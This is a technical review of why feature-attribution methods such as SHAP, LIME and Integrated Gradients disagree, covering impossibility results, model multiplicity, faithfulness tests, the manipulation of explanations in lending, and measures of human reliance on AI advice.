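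| Method | Neighbourhood | What $g$ has to match | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | tiny random noise added to the case | gradients | 3.2 |
| SmoothGrad | larger random noise added to the case | gradients | 3.2 |
| Gradient times input | the case scaled by a factor close to 1 | gradients | 5.12 |
| Integrated Gradients | the case scaled by factors from 0 to 1 | gradients | 2.56 |
| KernelSHAP | features switched off, with Shapley weights | outputs | 2.56 |
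| LIME | features switched off, with distance weights | outputs | 2.56 |

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input have the same loss, so their results, 2.56 and 5.12, differ only because they use different neighbourhoods. LIME and KernelSHAP agree here because switching off each feature in this model changes the output by a fixed amount, which a linear model can reproduce exactly. With an interaction such as $ab$, no linear model fits every combination of features, so the explanation depends on how each method weights the combinations.

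Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. If no model in $G$ matches $f$ everywhere, then an explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood must fit badly in some other. For example, any linear model is badly wrong about a sufficiently nonlinear $f$ at some input, so it fits badly in a neighbourhood around that input. No explanation is therefore best for every purpose. The theorem doesn't imply that two given methods will explain a given case differently, and it doesn't determine which neighbourhood a loan officer should care about.

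### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) examines what a user can infer from an attribution about how the model behaves for inputs close to the one being explained. For instance, a rejected applicant might want to know whether a slightly higher income would raise the score.

Bilodeau and colleagues' main result concerns methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction. It is linear if the attribution for a sum of two models is the sum of their attributions. The researchers also assume that the model could be any member of a fairly rich class, such as the functions that a moderately large neural network can represent. Under these assumptions, inferring the model's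 local behaviour from the attribution can be no more reliable than random guessing.

In a model with one feature, completeness forces the feature's contribution to equal $f(x)-f(x')$, where $x'$ is the baseline. This difference depends only on the values of $f$ at two points, so $f$ can be rising, falling or flat at $x$. In the machine example with the cold baseline, the gradient is 3.2, so more heat would raise the risk even though temperature has a contribution of −1.44. The theorem extends this to many features. In a rich enough class of models, almost any local behaviour is compatible with a given attribution, because the model's behaviour elsewhere can offset it.

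The theorem is about what a user can infer from one attribution. Sarpong and Commey take it to mean that disagreement between methods is mathematically unavoidable, but that doesn't follow. SHAP and Integrated Gradients could agree perfectly on a case and both mislead the applicant about the effect of a small rise in income.

The theorem is also a worst-case result over a class of models, so it doesn't show that attributions are uninformative for a particular trained model. In a linear regression, for example, a user can tell from the sign of a weight which way the output will move. The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, because the plain gradient isn't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues also point out that a user with a specific question can answer it directly by running the model on suitable variations of the case, so the theorem doesn't imply that local behaviour is unknowable.

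### What disagreement reveals about the model

Sarpong and Commey claim that most reported disagreement comes from comparing different quantities. They give an example, the plain gradient against KernelSHAP, but no count of published comparisons. They also propose calling a disagreement substantive only after checking that the methods explain the same output using the same features, treat missing features in the same way, share a baseline, and have small sampling errors.

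The experiments by Krishna and colleagues largely support the claim. Methods that measure similar things agreed when they explained the same output in terms of the same features and there was little sampling noise.

However, Sarpong and Commey overstate their case when they argue that disagreement between methods with different settings "reflects the choices, not the model". With a zero baseline, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients give identical results for any linear model, so the gap between 5.12 and 2.56 in the machine example shows that the risk score is nonlinear. Disagreement between SHAP and permutation importance likewise shows that a model has interactions. The size of a disagreement therefore depends on the model, although the choice of methods determines which of the model's properties can cause it.

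Text experiments by Neely and colleagues support the same conclusion. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT agreed closely on a recurrent network, but no longer did when the researchers replaced only the model, with DistilBERT. Sarpong and Commey note in their survey that the near-equivalence of the two methods depends on the network's architecture and does not necessarily hold for transformers.

### Separate explanations for parts of the data

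If interactions between features cause methods to disagree, one remedy is to split the data into regions where the model has few interactions and explain each region separately. Laberge and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs $x_0$ when $x_1$ is at least 0, and $x_2$ otherwise. Over all the data, methods disagree strongly about the importance of $x_1$. If the data are split close to $x_1=0$, the model is almost linear on each side and the methods agree.

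Laberge and colleagues find such regions with a decision tree they call an FD-Tree. At each step, the tree makes the split that most reduces interactions. One version measures interactions as the part of the model's output that no sum of single-feature terms can reproduce. The methods then explain each region using only cases from that region as background.

Laberge and colleagues tested FD-Trees on six datasets with random forests and gradient-boosted trees. Even a random split reduced disagreement, because cases within a smaller region are more alike and so have smaller contributions. To rule out smaller contributions as the main reason FD-Trees reduce disagreement, they compared FD-Trees with random trees and with ordinary decision trees fitted to the model's output. The ordinary trees produced the smallest contributions, but FD-Trees reduced disagreement the most.

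In a random forest that predicted hourly bicycle rentals, permutation importance ranked "working day" second, SHAP ranked it fourth, and partial dependence gave it no importance. Every FD-Tree for this dataset first separated working days from other days. The hour of the day mattered most at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. The methods disagreed about "working day" because it has little effect by itself but changes the effect of the hour.

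Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, extend the approach to disagreement caused by correlated features. Their example is the model

$$f=3X_1X_2+X_3+2X_4$$

where $X_2$ and $X_3$ are each either −1 or 1, and $X_4$ tends to be higher when $X_3$ is 1. Averaged over all the data, $X_1$ on its own has no effect, because positive and negative values of $X_2$ cancel out. With its interaction included, its effect is $3x_1x_2$. After a split on $X_2$, both calculations give $3x_1$ in one region and $-3x_1$ in the other. A split on $X_3$ does the same for the marginal and conditional effects of $X_4$, because $X_4$ can reveal nothing further about $X_3$ once $X_3$ is fixed.

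Herbinger and colleagues prove that when two such methods fill in missing features in the same way, the difference between their contributions is a weighted sum of interactions. When the methods differ only in using marginal or conditional expectations, the difference comes from the dependence between features. They also measured how much disagreement splitting removes on the bicycle data, using three types of model:

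| Source of disagreement in individual explanations | Left after one split | Left after three levels of splits |
|---|---|---|
| Including or leaving out interactions | 26–30% | 3–4% |
| Marginal or conditional expectations | 36–37% | 11–16% |

Part of this fall may occur because contributions are smaller in smaller regions, as with the random trees. Three levels of splits can also produce eight regions, each with its own explanation to read. The approach works best when effects change abruptly, such as from working days to weekends. When an interaction changes smoothly, such as the one between hour and temperature, full agreement may require many more regions.

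The methods also agree partly because the comparison has changed. On census data, the first split for random forests separated married from unmarried people. The contribution of a married person's age is then measured relative to other married people rather than to everyone. That may be a more useful comparison, but it answers a different question. Splitting to remove interactions also does not help with the conflict between the gradient and the Shapley values of the machine model $3a+b^2$, because that model has no interactions.

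### Equally accurate models

Explanations can also differ because they describe different models. Model multiplicity is the existence of several models that are about equally accurate but differ in their predictions or in the features they use. Suppose income $x_1$ and credit score $x_2$ are again always equal in the data. The three models below then give every applicant the same output, and no test on such data could show which is better. For an applicant with a value of 1 on both features, marginal Shapley values with a baseline of zero are:

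| Model | Output | Income | Credit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $2x_1-x_2$ | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The credit score has no influence in one model, all the influence in another, and a negative influence in the third. Each explanation is perfectly faithful, meaning that it reflects what its own model computes, but the models compute different things. A method that gave all three models the same contributions would misdescribe at least two of them.

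Real features are rarely correlated so strongly, but weaker correlations can also lead to conflicting explanations. In *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022) prove for a form of linear regression that the more strongly two features are correlated, the wider the range of weights each can have in a nearly optimal model. If a feature's range includes both positive and negative weights, its contribution can change sign from one such model to another.

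Brunet and colleagues then measured these conflicts on three datasets about credit and car insurance. For each dataset, they built two groups of models with very similar performance. The first contained 100 versions of the best model, trained identically except for the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The second contained the best 36 of 1,224 models, which could also differ in type and settings. They calculated Shapley values for 1,000 people, using the same random samples for every model so that sampling noise could not cause a conflict.

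| Chance that two models' explanations conflict | Models differ only in seed | Models may also differ in type and settings |
|---|---|---|
| Top three features not the same, or not with the same signs | 36–72% | 60–84% |
| At least one top-five feature changes sign | 0.6–20% | 20–63% |

The ranges cover the three datasets and two choices of baseline. When the threshold was set to accept half of the applicants, two models from the same group made different decisions about an applicant in only 4 to 13 per cent of cases. Conflicting reasons were therefore much more common than conflicting decisions, even when the models differed only by chance.

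Uncertain predictions don't reliably identify the people whose explanations are unstable. On two of the datasets, Brunet and colleagues found almost no relationship between how much the models' predictions varied and how well their explanations agreed. On the third, explanations agreed less when predictions varied more, but the correlation was weak to moderate. Models can assign an applicant the same risk and still respond differently to a change in income, because the value of a function at a point doesn't determine its slope there.

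Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on 24 datasets and kept only the test cases that all five put in the same class. The study then compared the SHAP explanations of every pair of models. In an analysis of 20 datasets, 76.8 per cent of pairs differed in at least one of the top three features, and 8.0 per cent had none of the three in common.

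Two explanations can easily differ in one of their top three features. If each top three were drawn at random from ten features, two would differ 99 per cent of the time and share no features 29 per cent of the time. The explanations are therefore clearly related, though often not close enough to give an applicant the same main reasons.

Explanations differed more between types of model. Those of tree-based models had an average rank correlation of 0.68 with one another but only 0.42 with those of logistic regression. XGBoost, a tree-based model, and logistic regression were also compared on 200 people in census data for whom they predicted the same income class. Their top three features differed in 99.5 per cent of cases. XGBoost consistently relied most on marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression relied most on education, sex and age. An auditor looking for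 reliance on sex might therefore flag logistic regression and pass XGBoost.

Thackshanaramana argues that the cause is the type of model: trees can represent interactions and a plain logistic regression cannot. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the number of comparisons (93,510) suggests:

- Logistic regression was 3.5 percentage points less accurate than XGBoost on average, so the models were not quite equally good.
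- The models agreed on the class but not necessarily on the probability, and different probabilities lead to different contributions.
- The study used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for logistic regression. With LIME, which it tried on five datasets, the gap in rank correlation between tree–tree and tree–linear pairs shrank from 0.26 to 0.08.
- As a control, it retrained XGBoost with different seeds and found a correlation of exactly 1. But XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so changing the seed probably left the model unchanged.

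The control also agrees poorly with the results for neural networks. In a smaller comparison in the same study, 34 per cent of pairs of neural networks had a rank correlation below 0.5, compared with 10 per cent of pairs of tree-based models. This finding and the results from Brunet and colleagues suggest that both the type of model and chance in training can change the reasons for a decision.

A faithful explanation holds only as long as the lender keeps the same model. An applicant told that existing credit lines counted against them might close an account before reapplying. If the lender has retrained its model by then, those credit lines might count in the applicant's favour. Brunet and colleagues therefore warn that explanations may be of little value to applicants, or even harm them, without some guarantee of how long the model will stay in use.

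## Whether a conflict can be settled

When two explanations of one prediction conflict, data scientists mostly keep the one whose method they already prefer or whose result looks right to them. In an online study by Krishna and colleagues, 25 participants, about half from universities and half from industry, each compared five pairs of explanations of COMPAS predictions. They were asked to assume that the model had correctly rated the defendant a high risk. If they saw a disagreement, they had to choose one of the two explanations or answer "it depends". They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7 per cent of the disagreements that involved it, compared with 7.0 per cent for gradient times input.

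Thirty-three per cent of the reasons concerned the method in general, such as its theory, its stability or how recently it was published. In 32 per cent of cases participants said that one explanation fitted their intuition better, and in 23 per cent that LIME and SHAP are the usual choice for tables. A method's popularity or date is poor evidence that it describes a particular model correctly. Intuition can be worse, because people who rely on it favour explanations that make the model look sensible. One participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to sensitive features such as age and race, and thought this could be a sign of biased data. If the network did rely on race, anyone who rejected that explanation as implausible would miss the problem.

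Of the 14 participants who had seen explanations disagree in their own work, seven used personal rules to choose between them, such as preferring methods that are easy to implement or well documented. Five had no way to resolve the disagreement, and two suggested measuring how faithful each explanation is. The first two groups, 12 people in all, make up the study's headline figure of 86 per cent who use arbitrary rules or don't know what to do.

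### Faithfulness tests

Most faithfulness tests run the model on altered copies of the case and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare eight of them. Two of the simplest are

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R}),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=s(x)-s(x^{R})$$

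where $s$ is the model's score for its prediction and $R$ is the set of features that the explanation ranks highest. Comprehensiveness deletes those features ($x^{\setminus R}$). The score should then fall a long way, so a high value is good. Sufficiency deletes everything else ($x^{R}$). The score should then hardly fall, so a low value is good.

The two tests can favour opposite explanations even for a very simple model. In the earlier example $f=ab+0.8c$, where $a$ is fuel and $b$ a spark, removing one feature at a time puts fuel and spark joint first, while Shapley values put $c$ first. If each explanation may name only one feature, the tests give:

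| Explanation | Feature named | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one feature at a time | fuel | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Shapley values | $c$ | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Comprehensiveness favours fuel because the test removes features from the full case. Sufficiency favours $c$ because fuel has no effect without a spark.

Infidelity, a third test, uses the sizes of the contributions as well as their order:

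$$\mathbb E_I\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^\top I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here $I$ is a random change to the input and $\phi$ is the list of contributions. The test compares the change in score predicted from the contributions with the actual change, so a low value is good. Shanklin and colleagues build a model with four features and three explanations of one prediction, and each explanation scores best on one of the three tests. The explanation with a perfect infidelity of 0 comes last on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

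Tests also conflict on real data. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (Barr, Fatsi and colleagues, 2023) compared tests of explanations for tabular classifiers and found that the tests disagreed, which leaves a user with no clear way to choose the most faithful explanation. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) reports that tests that alter an image pixel by pixel tend to agree with each other on how to rank explanation methods, as do tests that correlate contributions with the model's output. A researcher who uses only one kind of test may therefore see agreement on a ranking that another kind would contradict.

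The problem also affects the explanations that language models write in words. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), four models answered common-sense questions, and two tests checked whether their explanations were faithful. The tests gave opposite results in 48 per cent of cases on average, close to the 50 per cent expected if each result were decided by a coin toss.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts are not measurement errors. A list of important features can mean that the prediction depends on those features, that the features are enough to produce it, or that their contributions predict the effect of a change. Each test checks one of these claims, so the right test depends on which one the list is meant to support.

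Shanklin and colleagues apply this to the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. The official interpretation of the rules requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered, but prescribes no single method for selecting them. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed ranking the reasons by Shapley values, with an approved applicant as the baseline. Shanklin and colleagues think an approved applicant close to the threshold suits the purpose of the notice best, because the person refused needs to know where the application fell short.

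An explanation's purpose doesn't settle how it should treat interactions between features. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to the risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 points equally between credit history and credit use, so a notice limited to two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. If the lender had recorded the credit use wrongly, the applicant would have no reason to check it after reading the notice.

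Ranking factors by the effect of removing each one would solve this case, but it fails when either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty. Removing only one of them changes nothing, so neither gets any credit. A clear purpose can therefore settle some of the choices that cause a conflict, such as the baseline, but leave others open.

### A test that uses only real cases

Tests that alter the input have the same weakness as LIME and SHAP, because the altered cases may be unlike anything in the data. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) examines two such tests, PGI and PGU. PGI adds random noise to the features the explanation ranks highest and measures how much the output changes. PGU does the same to the features the explanation ranks lowest, where a small change counts in the explanation's favor.

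Suppose a model predicts class 1 whenever $x_1$ is above 0 and ignores $x_2$. For a case at (2, 2), adding a little noise to $x_1$ never moves it across the boundary, so PGI is zero whether the explanation names $x_1$ or $x_2$. Noise large enough to move it across also creates unrealistic cases. Rawal and colleagues add that tests of this kind favour explanation methods built in the same way. One can always design a method that minimises a test's error measure, and that method will score best on the test by definition.

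Their alternative, AXE, asks how well the features named by an explanation predict the model's output on real data. For each case, it works as follows:

1. Take the $n$ features with the largest contributions, regardless of sign.
2. Find the $k$ cases in the dataset that are most similar on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's output for the case from its outputs for those neighbours.

The score is the accuracy of these predictions. For the case at (2, 2), neighbours chosen by $x_1$ are all in class 1, while neighbours chosen by $x_2$ come from both classes, so AXE identifies $x_1$ without any noise. For a neural network's prediction that one patient had diabetes, AXE scored SHAP at 1.0, Integrated Gradients at 0.8, LIME at 0.6 and the plain gradient at 0.4.

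Rawal and colleagues also tried all three tests on ten models like those Slack and colleagues had built. Each model based its decisions on a protected feature such as race but made either LIME or SHAP report a harmless one. AXE always scored explanations that named the protected feature above those that named the harmless one. PGI failed to do so for three models and PGU for seven. However, the conditions suited AXE, because each model used a single feature and AXE measured how well a single feature predicted the output.

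A feature can also predict a model's output without causing it. If income and credit score are always equal and a model uses only income, an explanation that names credit score gets the same AXE score as one that names income. A lender whose model uses race could pass the AXE test with an explanation that names postcode, if postcode predicts race closely enough. AXE can rank conflicting explanations without artificial cases, but it ranks them by how informative the named features are in the data.

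### Combining explanations

A practitioner can average conflicting explanations instead of choosing between them. *AGREE* (Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2023) converts each method's contributions into ranks and averages the ranks. A refined version gives more weight to methods that agree more with the others. It measures agreement either by the overlap in top features or by comparing neighbourhoods. When neighbourhoods are compared, two methods agree on a case if the cases with similar explanations to it under one method also have similar explanations to it under the other.

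To evaluate the combined ranking, they used it to weight features in a nearest-neighbour classifier and observed how its performance declined. They report that comparing neighbourhoods estimates disagreement more precisely than feature overlap does, especially for individual predictions, and still works with many features. These results support their measure of disagreement but are weaker evidence that the combined ranking is faithful, because features that help a nearest-neighbour classifier need not be the ones the black-box model uses.

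Averaging makes sense when explanations differ only by random error. Ten runs of KernelSHAP on one prediction all estimate the same quantity, so their mean will usually be closer to it than a single run. Averaging makes less sense when the methods measure different things. For the overheated machine, three of the six methods compared earlier rank temperature first and three rank age first. The average rank is 1.5 for both features, a tie that none of the six methods produces and that does not seem to answer any useful question.

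The average also depends on which methods are included. Without SmoothGrad, one of the three methods that rank temperature first, age would have the top average rank. Giving more weight to methods that agree with others does not break the tie here, since each method agrees with two others about the top feature. In general, this weighting gives more influence to methods that have similar methods in the group, so adding a near copy of one method increases its influence both by adding a vote and by raising its weight.

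An average of ranks also leaves out the signs of the contributions, so it can hide a conflict over whether a feature counts for or against refusal. Pirie and colleagues mention a simpler display by Roy and colleagues that shows such conflicts without resolving them. It colours a feature green if LIME and SHAP give it the same sign and red if they do not.

### Training models so that explanations agree

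Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, propose to avoid the conflict by training the model differently. They make consensus between explanation methods one of the aims of training, alongside accurate prediction. In general terms, the model then minimises

$$L=L_{\text{prediction}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{disagreement}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much prediction error is worth accepting for more agreement.

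The machine example shows how making explanation methods agree can reduce a model's accuracy. Suppose the model is $3a+cb^2$ and $c$ is learned from data in which its true value is 1. Gradient times input gives temperature a contribution of $2cb^2$ and Integrated Gradients gives it $cb^2$, so the gap between them is $cb^2$. Reducing $c$ to 0.5 halves the gap but lowers the overheated machine's score from the correct 5.56 to 4.28. Setting $c$ to zero removes the gap, but the model then ignores temperature.

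A penalty on disagreement can't improve the best possible fit to the training data, and it usually makes the fit worse. Accuracy could drop less on new data, and a model that would otherwise overfit might even become more accurate. The change in accuracy depends on how nonlinear the real relationship is and on the size of $\lambda$.

Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that consensus doesn't by itself make a model more interpretable. They see it as a sanity check, because the choice of explanation method matters less if the methods agree. A lender building a new model may accept some loss of accuracy to get that agreement. Retraining doesn't help an applicant the lender has already refused based on an existing model, because it replaces the model without showing which explanation of the old one was faithful.

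### Agreement as evidence

Both averaging and consensus training rely to some extent on the idea that an explanation is more likely to be right if several methods give it. The argument has four steps:

1. Several methods give the same explanation of a prediction.
2. If the explanation were an artefact of one method, the others would probably not share it.
3. The explanation therefore probably reflects what the model computes.
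4. If it reflects what the model computes, it is right.

Whether explanations agree depends on the measure of agreement, but the argument rests mainly on the inference from agreement to robustness. *XALIGN* treats agreement across methods as a practical indicator of robustness, because it is stronger evidence that a pattern doesn't come from one technique. In its German Credit example, TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME all showed that savings below 100 marks raised the predicted risk, and the rules extracted from the random forest showed the same effect.

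Agreement between two explanation methods is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose each method correctly identifies the most important of five features 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the other four features, they agree on the right feature in 64 per cent of cases and on the same wrong one in 1 per cent, so when they agree, they are right more than 98 per cent of the time. If they always make the same errors, they always agree but are right only 80 per cent of the time.

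Popular methods are far from independent. TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values, so the three methods in *XALIGN* provide fewer than three separate pieces of evidence. LIME and KernelSHAP both switch features off, and both can rely on the model's behaviour in unrealistic cases. For "other instalment plans" in the same dataset, all three attribution methods agreed, but the extracted rules indicated the opposite direction. The attributions may still be right, because the rule counts measure how often a feature value appears in the trees, not how much it changes the prediction. But a user who compared only the three attribution methods would have missed a reason for caution.

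A faithfulness test can make the same error as the method it is supposed to check. When Rawal and colleagues used models designed to fool LIME or SHAP, those models often fooled the faithfulness tests PGI and PGU too, so passing one of those tests would have added false confidence. Agreement between methods is also poor evidence if developers have used consensus training, which trains a model to make certain methods agree, because those methods may then agree even when they are both misleading.

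Agreement is stronger evidence that explanations are correct when the methods behind them work differently, but such methods can also disagree without either being wrong. Agreement is therefore better evidence for explanations than disagreement is against them.

The last step is true only if "right" means faithful to the model. Several methods may correctly report that a model counts a harmless feature against an applicant, and the model may still be wrong to do so. *XALIGN* also notes that agreement does not show that a model is correct, fair or causally valid.

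### Choosing the convenient explanation

When no test settles a conflict, whoever supplies the explanation can choose the one that suits them. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, by Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, describes how a provider could do this without changing the model or its data. The provider could switch to another method, change a setting such as the number of altered copies of the input that LIME makes, or rerun a method that uses random sampling until it produces a convenient explanation. If each run has a one-in-ten chance of leaving a certain feature out of the top five, 20 runs have an 88 per cent chance of omitting it at least once.

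Their main example uses counterfactual explanations, which list changes to the input that would reverse a decision. For one applicant in an Australian credit dataset, one algorithm changed only the entry for having a bank account, another changed only the entry for other investments, and a third changed all 14 features. The provider could bring any feature into the explanation by switching algorithms. Some algorithms also let the provider specify which features may appear. A bank that favoured one demographic group could leave group membership out of the explanation and tell a rejected applicant that double the income would have secured the loan. The explanation might well be true, but it would hide the discrimination.

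Goethals and colleagues suggest that providers might do this to avoid liability, promote their own beliefs or increase profits. They use Bordt and colleagues' 2022 distinction between cooperative and adversarial settings. Data scientists debugging their own company's model are in a cooperative setting, where several different explanations can help them find its faults. A bank and an applicant who suspects discrimination have opposing interests, so the bank has a reason to pick the explanation that is hardest to contest.

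Faithfulness tests give limited protection against this kind of selection, because the chosen explanation can be technically correct. A stronger safeguard would be to make lenders fix the method, baseline and settings before they see any case, and to let an auditor rerun the calculation. That would stop lenders from choosing case by case, though they could still pick a method that tends to produce convenient explanations. An applicant who receives only one explanation cannot tell that another method would have given a different reason.

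## How reliance and trust are measured

To test whether conflicting explanations help a loan officer or a doctor, researchers need cases with known answers, a model that gets some of them wrong, and a record of which predictions each person follows. They can summarise that record in several ways, and whether a group of users seems to have improved can depend on which one they choose.

### Two designs

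In a concurrent design, participants see the case and the model's prediction together and make one decision. In a sequential design, they decide first, then see the prediction and may revise their answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when they should. Twenty used a sequential design and four a concurrent one, so some used both.

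In the concurrent design, participants see the model's prediction together with the case, as they would in most decision software. This design measures how often their answers match the model's right and wrong predictions, but not why they match. A participant who gives the same wrong answer as the model may have copied it or made the same mistake independently. A control group that never sees the predictions can show how much the model changes decisions on average, but not which decisions it changes.

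The sequential design records people's answers before and after they see the model's advice, so it shows for every decision whether the advice changed the answer. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue that it makes an ethical difference whether the advice led someone into an error or the person would have erred anyway. But the design may alter the behaviour it measures, because people who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it, and they may think harder about the case than they would at work.

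Fogliato and colleagues compared the two designs in a study where participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. They found no clear difference in accuracy or error rates. Guo, Wu and colleagues reanalysed the data in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) and found that the best achievable scores differed between the designs, so similar accuracy doesn't prove that people used the predictions equally well in both.

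### Measures of reliance

The agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the model's prediction. The switch rate, which requires a sequential design, is the share of decisions that people change after seeing the prediction. Neither rate accounts for whether the prediction was right.

Agreement can also be high by chance. If a model refuses 90 per cent of loan applicants and an officer refuses 90 per cent at random, they will agree on about 82 per cent of cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

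$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each of them chooses each answer. The officer who refuses at random has a kappa of about 0, and perfect agreement gives 1.

For numerical estimates, researchers can use the weight of advice, which measures how far a person moves towards the model:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{model's estimate}-\text{first estimate}}$$

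If a valuer first puts a house at £200,000, sees a model's estimate of £240,000 and settles on £210,000, the advice has a weight of 0.25, because the valuer moved a quarter of the way to the model's estimate. The weight is the same whether the house is worth £240,000 or £190,000, so it doesn't show whether the valuer was right to change the estimate. It is undefined if the first estimate equals the model's.

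Overreliance (wrong predictions followed) and underreliance (right ones rejected) do take correctness into account. Schemmer and colleagues narrow these measures to cases where the person and the model disagreed at first, because nobody can tell whom a person relied on if both gave the same answer from the start. Their two measures are

$$\text{relative AI reliance}=\frac{\text{switches to a right prediction}}{\text{right predictions where the user was first wrong}}$$

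$$\text{relative self-reliance}=\frac{\text{right first answers kept}}{\text{wrong predictions where the user was first right}}$$

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance should both be high. A person who always switches to the model's answer scores 100 per cent on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, and a person who never changes an answer gets the opposite scores.

Researchers don't use terms for reliance uniformly. Raees and Papangelis list three names for switching from a wrong answer to the model's right one: "appropriate reliance" in the traditional scheme, "correct AI reliance" in Schemmer and colleagues' scheme, and "beneficial over-reliance" in Cabitza and colleagues' scheme. The third scheme also uses odds ratios instead of proportions, according to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024). Overreliance figures from different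 papers may therefore not be comparable.

### A worked example

Two groups judge the same 20 cases, each with two possible answers. The model is right on 12 and wrong on 8. A typical member of group A follows 11 of the right predictions and 6 of the wrong ones. A typical member of group B has seen a warning, perhaps a second explanation that conflicts with the first, and follows 9 of the right predictions and 4 of the wrong ones.

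For the measures that use first answers, suppose also that members of both groups initially disagreed with 6 of the right predictions and 5 of the wrong ones, and kept their first answer whenever the model's prediction matched it. For kappa, suppose that the model gave each of the two answers 10 times, which makes chance agreement 50 per cent.

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 13/20 = 65% | 13/20 = 65% |
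| Agreement rate | 17/20 = 85% | 13/20 = 65% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Switch rate | 8/20 = 40% | 4/20 = 20% |
| Overreliance | 6/8 = 75% | 4/8 = 50% |
| Underreliance | 1/12 = 8% | 3/12 = 25% |
| Relative AI reliance | 5/6 = 83% | 3/6 = 50% |
| Relative self-reliance | 2/5 = 40% | 4/5 = 80% |

The table shows that with the warning, overreliance fell by a third, underreliance tripled, and accuracy did not change. A researcher who reported only overreliance would call the warning a success. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported overreliance and 8 reported underreliance, so at least 5 reported overreliance without underreliance, although some of these may have used relative AI reliance instead.

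The first answers also affect how the overreliance figures should be read. In each group, three of the wrong predictions that people followed matched mistakes they had already made. The model led members of group A into error three times and members of group B once. A concurrent design would have produced the same overreliance figures but would not have shown which mistakes people had made before seeing the model's prediction.

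### Wariness and discrimination

Let $p$ be the share of predictions that are right, $u$ underreliance and $o$ overreliance. With two possible answers, rejecting a wrong prediction always gives the right answer, so a user's accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy}=p(1-u)+(1-p)(1-o)$$

If two groups see the same predictions and have the same accuracy, the differences between them must cancel out:

$$\Delta u=-\frac{1-p}{p}\,\Delta o$$

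Any fall in overreliance then requires a rise in underreliance. In the example, $p$ is 0.6, so if overreliance falls by 25 percentage points, underreliance rises by $25\times 0.4/0.6$, or about 17 points. Group B rejected two more wrong predictions and two more right ones, so its number of correct decisions didn't change. With more than two possible answers, this relationship is less exact, because someone who rejects a wrong prediction may choose another wrong answer.

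Group B might have become better at telling right predictions from wrong ones, or it might only have become warier. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates these two possibilities. It assumes that each prediction seems more or less believable to the user and that the user follows it if its believability exceeds some threshold. Right predictions seem more believable on average, but the two kinds overlap. If believability follows a normal distribution with the same spread for both kinds, the distance between the two averages is the user's sensitivity:

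$$d'=z(1-u)-z(o)$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. Sensitivity is $1.38-0.67=0.71$ for group A and $0.67-0=0.67$ for group B. By this measure group B has a stricter threshold but discriminates no better.

Greater wariness alone could explain why group B does better on a simpler measure, the gap between how often people follow right predictions and how often they follow wrong ones. The gap is 25 percentage points in group B and 17 in group A, but people who follow nearly every prediction have little room for a gap. If group A kept the same sensitivity but became wary enough to follow only 75 per cent of right predictions, it would, according to the theory, follow 49 per cent of wrong ones, almost exactly as group B does. This reasoning assumes normal distributions, and 20 cases are far too few to test that assumption.

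The experimental model was wrong on 40 per cent of the cases, and many models in use are better than that. Applying the same follow rates to a model that is wrong 13 per cent of the time gives:

| Behaviour | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.87 × 0.917 + 0.13 × 0.25 | 83% |
| Group B | 0.87 × 0.75 + 0.13 × 0.50 | 72% |
| Follow every prediction | 0.87 × 1 + 0.13 × 0 | 87% |

Group B's accuracy is now about 11 points below group A's, because there are fewer wrong predictions to catch and more right ones to reject by mistake. The two groups are equally accurate only when the model is right exactly 60 per cent of the time. The calculation assumes that people don't adjust to the better model, but they might well follow it more once they noticed how often it was right.

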